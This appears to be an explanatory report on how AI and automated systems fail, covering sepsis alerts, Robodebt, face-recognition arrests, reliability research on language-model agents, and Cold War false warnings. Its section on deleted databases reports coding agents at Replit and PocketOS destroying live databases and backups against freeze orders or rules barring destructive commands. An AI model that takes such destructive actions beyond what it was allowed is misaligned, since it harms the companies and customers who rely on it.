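In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. With the definition used to train the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common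 early step when sepsis is suspected. It did not fall when the cut-off was the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics.

Studies that count patients can understate the burden of alerts on staff, who may receive many alerts about one person. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used 31,951 hospital stays near Boston to evaluate a version of a sepsis prediction model that the hospitals had not retrained. When they counted patients, they found six false alerts for every correct one and an AUROC of 0.86. When they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every correct one and an AUROC of 0.62.

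Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommended this in 2026 but noted that it does not make the alerts more accurate. In the preprint by Tuttle and colleagues, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later correct one.

Many hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic told Wong and his co-authors that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

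These studies did not measure whether either version changed the number of deaths. The 1,709 missed cases in Michigan are not a count of people harmed, because doctors could recognise sepsis without an alert. A missed case causes additional harm if staff are reassured by the absence of an alert, and a false alert can lead to unnecessary antibiotics or take a nurse away from a sicker patient. Estimating the total harm would require comparing similar patients treated with and without the alerts.

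### Robodebt

Australia reduces many welfare payments when the recipient earns money, and calculates them fortnightly. In 2015 the government introduced a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry established in 2022, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

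The software divided a person's income for the tax year evenly across 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported while on benefits, and treated the difference as undeclared earnings. This works only for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

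Suppose a student receives benefits from July to December, then graduates and earns A$26,000 between January and June. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the software assigns the student an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of that year.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |

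The student correctly reported no income while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden A$13,000. The resulting debt depends on the benefit's rules. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the student would receive a false debt of A$5,850. (The real rules were more complicated.)

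The arithmetic in this example is correct, but the annual total does not show when the student earned the money, so no program could work out the fortnightly figures from it alone. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it would have the same annual income and might really owe A$5,850. The task is therefore close to what Raji and colleagues call an impossible one. Telling the two people apart requires payslips or other evidence, and a person asked in 2015 about a debt from 2010–11 would have needed payslips at least four years old.

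Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some of these people may have owed the government money, but averaging could not establish which of them did or how much.

The debts also caused distress. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. This testimony does not establish how many deaths the scheme caused.

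The government had several warnings. In 2017 Whiteford pointed out the problem and thought that officials "can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. An administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but its rulings helped the people who had appealed and did not end the scheme.

The commission's final report, published in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its head, Catherine Holmes, had expected to explain how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The commission judged a compensation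 scheme too complex to set up and recommended higher welfare payments instead, according to SBS. Higher payments would not help people who had been wrongly charged but no longer claimed benefits.

### Arrests after false face matches

Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. Police often use it to compare an image of an unknown suspect with a large database of photographs, such as those from driving licences, and the software returns the closest matches.

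Searching a large database of faces can produce many false matches even if the software is rarely wrong about a single pair. Suppose it wrongly matches one pair in a million. A search of 10 million photographs then produces ten false matches on average. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, only one of the 11 matches is correct. If the culprit is not in the database, every match is false. Showing police only the closest match does not solve this, because some face will be the closest even when the culprit's is not there.

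Other evidence can narrow down the matches. If one person in 100 in the database lives near the crime scene, the ten false matches include only 0.1 local people on average. A match with someone who lives nearby is therefore much stronger evidence than a match with someone hundreds of miles away, unless there is reason to think the culprit travelled.

When police in Jacksonville, Florida, investigated the sale of a stolen car in April 2025, facial recognition software rated Jalil Richardson an "85 percent match" for a man in surveillance footage, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Such a score measures how similar two faces are, not the chance that they belong to the same person. The police did not give enough weight to the fact that Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina. His time cards also showed that he had been at work.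 He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor. The only other investigative step that Reason identified was a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother. But a line-up is a poor check on a face match. As the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in a related lawsuit, the software selects an innocent person because they resemble the culprit, and police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble that innocent person rather than the culprit. A witness is therefore likely to choose the same wrong face as the software, a common-mode failure.

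Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was in jail from July 2025 until Christmas Eve after facial recognition misidentified her as a suspect in a bank fraud case in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Thubron, in *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her*, reports that a detective had compared the suspect with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and social media pictures, a check that also relied on her appearance. Her bank records later showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She lost her house, car and dog because she could not pay her bills from jail. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reported in September that she had sued, alleging that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for her arrest.

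The ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police arrested after false matches since 2019. Like an incident database, this count omits cases that never became public and cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

A trial in Western Australia provides better figures, though for a different use. Police there scanned more than 905,000 passing faces for people they were already looking for. According to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, the system raised 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. Police reported an error rate of 0.0009% because they divided by all the faces scanned, but about 4% of the alerts were wrong. That is far better than in the hypothetical search, but if police arrested people on alerts alone, which Western Australia does not allow, about one arrest in 25 would be wrong.

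Some US police forces have similar rules. Detroit stopped making arrests based only on face recognition after it wrongly arrested Robert Williams, whom it later agreed to pay $300,000. But these rules only help if officers follow them. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, although he says their policy treated a match only as a lead. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether the detective is liable.

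### Who notices the harm, and where the fault lies

All four systems lacked information they needed, and their operators relied on a person to catch the resulting errors.

| System | Missing information | Person expected to catch errors | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The second sensor's reading | Pilot | 346 deaths |
| Original sepsis model | Reliable signs of sepsis before doctors suspect it | Doctor or nurse | Not measured |
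| Robodebt | Income in each fortnight | Welfare recipient | A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts |
| Face recognition | Evidence other than appearance | Detective | At least 15 wrongful arrests in the US |

The two MAX crashes were obvious, and regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second. Harm from the other systems was easier to miss because it was spread among people who often did not know others had the same problem. A patient whose sepsis the model missed would probably never learn that the hospital had calculated a score. People who received false debt notices knew about them, but many had little money for a lawyer. Lipps could prove her innocence with ordinary bank records, yet she spent months in jail before anyone examined them.

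Better software would have prevented some of this harm. MCAS needed to compare readings from sensors already on the aircraft, so much of the fault lay in its design, although Boeing also chose to rely on pilots it hadn't told about the system. The sepsis model's main fault was also technical, because Epic trained it to predict the wrong target. The second version performs better. But hospitals could have found the weakness earlier by running the model silently on their own patients before using its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version.

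Robodebt's fault lay almost entirely in the decision to use averages as proof of debt, because faultless code would have produced the same false debts. With face recognition, the fault lies partly in the software and partly in how police use it. More accurate software would produce fewer false matches, but it cannot identify a culprit whose photograph is not in the database. Police can prevent a wrongful arrest after a false match by checking where the person was at the time of the crime.

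## How reliable are language-model agents, and does reliability rise with capability?

Each system in the previous section did one narrow job, but a language model will attempt almost any task that people can put into words, including many that it performs unreliably. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as web browsers, code editors and databases so that it can carry out a task in many steps.

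### Invented court cases

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly submitted court documents that cite cases a language model made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about such filings. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer relied on fabricated case law from ChatGPT. Courts have responded with fines and other penalties. In May 2026, according to Charlotin, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 and required the lawyer to take further legal training and send the court's order to the client and the bar.

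Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions on the list in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The count tripled in under ten months, but as with other incident databases, the growth may come from wider use or closer checking rather than from less accurate models.

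Legal research tools that use language models first search real legal documents and then pass the results to the model, which should reduce made-up answers. They still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. Even at 17%, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one false answer, if the errors were independent.

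The evidence in these cases points mainly to incompetence, since the lawyers wanted real cases and the models could not reliably supply them. (Fabrication may still count as misalignment if the model could have admitted that it did not know.)

### Deleted databases

Coding agents can do damage before anyone checks their work. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The main evidence therefore suggests that the agent disregarded its instructions. But the agent still had access to the live database, so the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it.

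The best-documented case of 2026 occurred on 24 April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses and was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent made a single call to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the production database, which PocketOS's customers depended on, and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

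There is evidence of both disregard and incompetence. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. But according to the OECD's entry, the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Tom's Guide reports in *'I guessed instead of verifying'* that when the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying. If it wrongly classified the command as harmless, it broke the rule by mistake. The agent's explanation cannot settle this, because a model generates such text after the event and the text may not describe what produced the command.

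Crane also blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors in his own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway's interface wiped the backups along with the main database. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less established source, says that Railway's chief executive later helped restore data but full reconstruction would take weeks. Backups that the agent could not delete would have limited the damage, whether the agent misunderstood the command or disregarded its instructions.

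### How small errors add up

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one wrong step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
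| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects an error. A coding agent can often test its program, find a mistake and fix it. If it repairs nine in ten of its errors, a 1% error rate per step becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Some errors can't be corrected, though, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

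### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, using a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

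Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would take to do the task. If T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

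Under the model, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 0.5^(t/T50) equals 0.8 when t/T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR's results have mostly been worse than this prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. METR has since added tasks and corrected a modelling mistake. The newer figures for the last three models in this table come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026.

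| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Ratio to 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min | 0.10 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. However, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 50% horizon and from 27 to 170 minutes for the 80% horizon. If the model's true 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 102 minutes, well inside that second interval.

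The long tasks contribute much of this uncertainty. METR's newer suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People have been timed on five of those, and METR estimated the time for the rest (METR, 2026). The choice of statistical model also matters. The correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In a post on the original paper's limitations, one of its main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

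METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of somebody's job. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

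An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. A user who retries a failed task may therefore be asking the agent for something it cannot do.

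### Does an agent become steadier as it works?

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026 after reading a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton (2026). Hamilton used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^κ). The scale λ sets how long an agent typically lasts, and the shape κ sets how its hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls when κ is lower. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human figure.

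If κ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/0.6), or about 0.15, of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the recent results. An agent with a five-hour 50% horizon would then have a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds, compared with about four minutes under a constant hazard. But METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, and Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons are deeply uncertain at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires.

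A falling curve of this shape may also result from a mix of easy and hard tasks, rather than from any change in the hazard during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent completes 71% of one-hour tasks (the average of 92% and 50%) and 25% of eight-hour tasks (the average of 50% and nearly zero). A single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 6% at eight hours. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, when nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completes are easy ones.

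*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve of METR's form can arise from tasks with constant hazards whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The three recent models in the table all meet this condition. Zhao then uses repeated runs to distinguish constant hazards from falling ones. If the hazard is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. If the hazard falls during the task, succeeding twice is less likely, because the agent must get through the risky beginning two times.

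In METR's older data, the five leading models succeeded twice too often for their risk of failure per minute to be falling as a task goes on, given Zhao's assumptions. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. One of the assumptions, which the data cannot confirm, is that longer tasks are not also harder per minute. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths. Until they do, the curves are weak evidence about whether agents recover from their mistakes.

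### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may fail at the same 20% every time, or it may fail unpredictably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure such differences separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general research and file handling, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

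To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times. An agent that succeeded in a share p of the runs scored (2p − 1)² for that task. It scored 1 if all five runs succeeded or all five failed, and 0.36 if four succeeded. The researchers also compared the agent's actions and costs from one run to the next.

The robustness tests reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under these conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

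To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, in 70% of the cases where it states 70% confidence. But if it states 70% every time, its confidence doesn't help the user find the 30% that went wrong. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the probability that a success receives higher confidence than a failure.

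Rabanser and colleagues measured safety by having a language model read the records of the agents' work and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They left this score out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

| Dimension | Results for newer models |
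|---|---|
| Consistency | Little improvement, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones |
| Robustness | Most coped well with tool failures and format changes, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration improved clearly, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation |

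Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. However, the consistency score can fall when an agent gets better. If an old model fails a task five times out of five and a new one succeeds four times out of five, the score drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model. Some of the apparent stagnation may come from tasks that agents could never do before and can now do some of the time.

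Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Its two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, a different software framework around the models might change the results, and the language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Still, the findings on rewording and discrimination matter in practice. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" should get the same result, and a company that wants people to review only doubtful cases needs an agent whose confidence separates its successes from its failures.

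### Scattered errors and longer reasoning

The Hot Mess study, introduced in the first section, measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts (variance) instead of repeating (bias). Hägele and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, to questions about AI safety, and to programming tasks. For the programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed, so they could distinguish an agent that kept failing the same test from one that failed a different test each time.

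Errors were more scattered on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, but those questions were also harder. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had more scattered errors, even though their accuracy was similar. Differences between questions can't explain this result, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes scatter. A model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and, for most models, error-incoherence fell slightly.

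Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, consistent error (bias) fell faster than scattered error (variance). The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

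A larger model can make fewer scattered errors than a smaller one even when they make up a larger share of its total error. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance (the scattered part of the error) of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.08. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.13 and variance also falls, but its share of the total rises from 25% to 62%. That share describes the kind of errors that remain and cannot show whether the larger model is more dangerous.

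Hägele and colleagues also worry that if developers specify the wrong objective, bias from that objective would come to dominate as models improve. METR's observation that GPT-5 always failed some tasks could still be consistent with the finding of scattered errors, because METR counts six failures as the same result even if the agent failed in six different ways.

### Fewer failures per task, but more tasks

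More capable agents have failed less often on tasks of a given difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about half of METR's one-hour tasks, while METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, predicts that it would fail about one in five 70-minute tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's original paper, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. This is compatible with the results of Rabanser and colleagues, who separated reliability from the share of tasks an agent completes.

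The total number of failures also depends on how many tasks people assign to agents. If the failure rate falls from 50% to 20%, the total still rises if people assign more than two and a half times as many tasks. People may also give a better agent harder work. An agent given only tasks as long as its 50% horizon fails half of them, however long that horizon becomes.

Improvements in an agent can also lead people to check its work less, as happens with drivers who supervise automated cars. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month and it fails half of them. Staff check everything carefully and miss 2% of the failures, so 10 go unnoticed. The company then buys an agent that fails only 20% of the time and gives it 5,000 tasks a month. The staff are now less attentive and miss 10% of the 1,000 failures, so 100 go unnoticed. The share of tasks that end in an unnoticed failure has doubled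 from 1% to 2%.

The harm from each failure depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A company can let such an agent write code but deny it permission to change live data, so a wrong command produces an error message instead of an outage.

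## Can an incompetent system cause a catastrophe?

An agent that deletes a company's database harms that company and its customers. A catastrophe, meaning an event that kills thousands of people or more, may seem beyond an incompetent system. One argument is that the system would have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it. Small errors add up over many steps, so it would probably fail long before the end, and people would notice and switch it off.

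This argument is strong for disasters that need a long plan, such as designing and releasing a new disease. It is weaker when people have already built dangerous equipment that a single wrong output can set off. A nuclear missile takes great competence to build, but a faulty warning could lead someone to launch it. People also don't always withdraw a bad system quickly. Robodebt, for example, raised unlawful debts for more than four years.

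### False warnings of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and radar to watch for each other's missiles. A land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine could have taken less, so a president might have had only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received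 a call reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call President Carter, a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. (The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates his call to a false alarm in June 1980 instead.)

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Hart and Goldwater, traced the alarm to a faulty circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number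 of missiles, and the faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to twos.

Officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD then changed its software to recognise the error. But the new software did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later gave its test messages a different format from attack warnings and added a display that showed what it was sending to the other posts.

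A broken part started the 1980 alarms, so they were only partly competence failures. Still, a better design would have checked each outgoing message against the sensor data. A Soviet alarm on 26 September 1983 was a clearer failure of perception. A new satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more, probably because it mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would not have started with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

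In all these cases, people had a second source of evidence and enough time to check it. The US system deliberately combined satellites, which detect a missile's heat, with radar, which detects the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false alarm from a heat sensor but is unlikely to cause one from a radar at the same time. A second heat sensor with a similar view would have been much less useful.

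Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people evaluated the warnings and only they could order a response. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a false alarm could have been far more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In the 18 months to June 1980, the US military held four conferences to assess a possible threat to North America, and only one followed an actual missile launch, which was part of a Soviet training exercise. If false alarms this serious happen twice a year and the two countries are in a crisis 1% of the time, one will happen during a crisis every 50 years on average, when officers would have more reason to believe it.

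The senators also worried that, after repeated false data, staff might be too busy looking for the fault to recognise a real attack.

The risk would be greater if the warning system could act by itself. Arnold and Toner imagine a US missile-defence system that mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and automatically fires interceptors. In their scenario, Chinese commanders mistake the interceptors for an attack and retaliate. The false alarm resembles the one in 1983.

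### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. A Patriot battery tracks objects with radar, classifies them, and can fire automatically or recommend that its crew fire.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder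 to check with other units.

On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew had not decided to fire. Their headquarters ordered them to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The second shooting came ten days after the first. People had noticed that Patriots could misidentify aircraft, but the army could not simply withdraw them while Iraq was firing missiles. The crews also had less time and less independent information than the officers at NORAD. Few people died because each mistake involved a single aircraft, but the same kind of error in a nuclear warning system could have killed millions.

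### Many units failing on the same day

A system with little power can still do great harm if thousands of copies fail together. Suppose a company has 1,000 units, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If the units fail independently, about one fails each day. If they all fail because of one shared fault, the average is the same, but all 1,000 fail on the same day, about once every three years.

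| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a whole year with no failures | Practically zero | 69% |
| Failures on the worst day in 1,000, typically | 5 or 6 | 1,000 |

If the units shared a fault, the company would probably see no failures in its first year and might conclude that the units were perfectly reliable. This undermines the argument that people would notice an incompetent system before it did much harm.

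If every failure does equal harm, the expected harm is the same whether units fail independently or together because of a shared fault. But 1,000 simultaneous failures may do more than 1,000 times as much harm as one, because repair staff and emergency services cannot deal with them all. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of units that fail on the same day, so ten failures are 100 times as bad as one. The average daily harm is then about 2 with independent failures and 1,000 with a shared fault. Even if shared faults cause only 1% of each unit's failures, they account for about five-sixths of the total harm.

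The security company CrowdStrike caused a very large common-mode failure on 19 July 2024 when it sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting cyberattacks. The file made Falcon check 21 values when the program had supplied only 20. This error crashed the whole computer because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

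CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair by hand many of the computers that had already crashed. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike's failure was an ordinary programming error, but an update to an AI model can reach its users just as quickly.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

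On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for help at once that the assistants fell behind, and some cars stayed where they were, blocking traffic.

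Waymo told a state regulator that there were 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 of its cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority instead reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because it counted each stoppage as a separate car.

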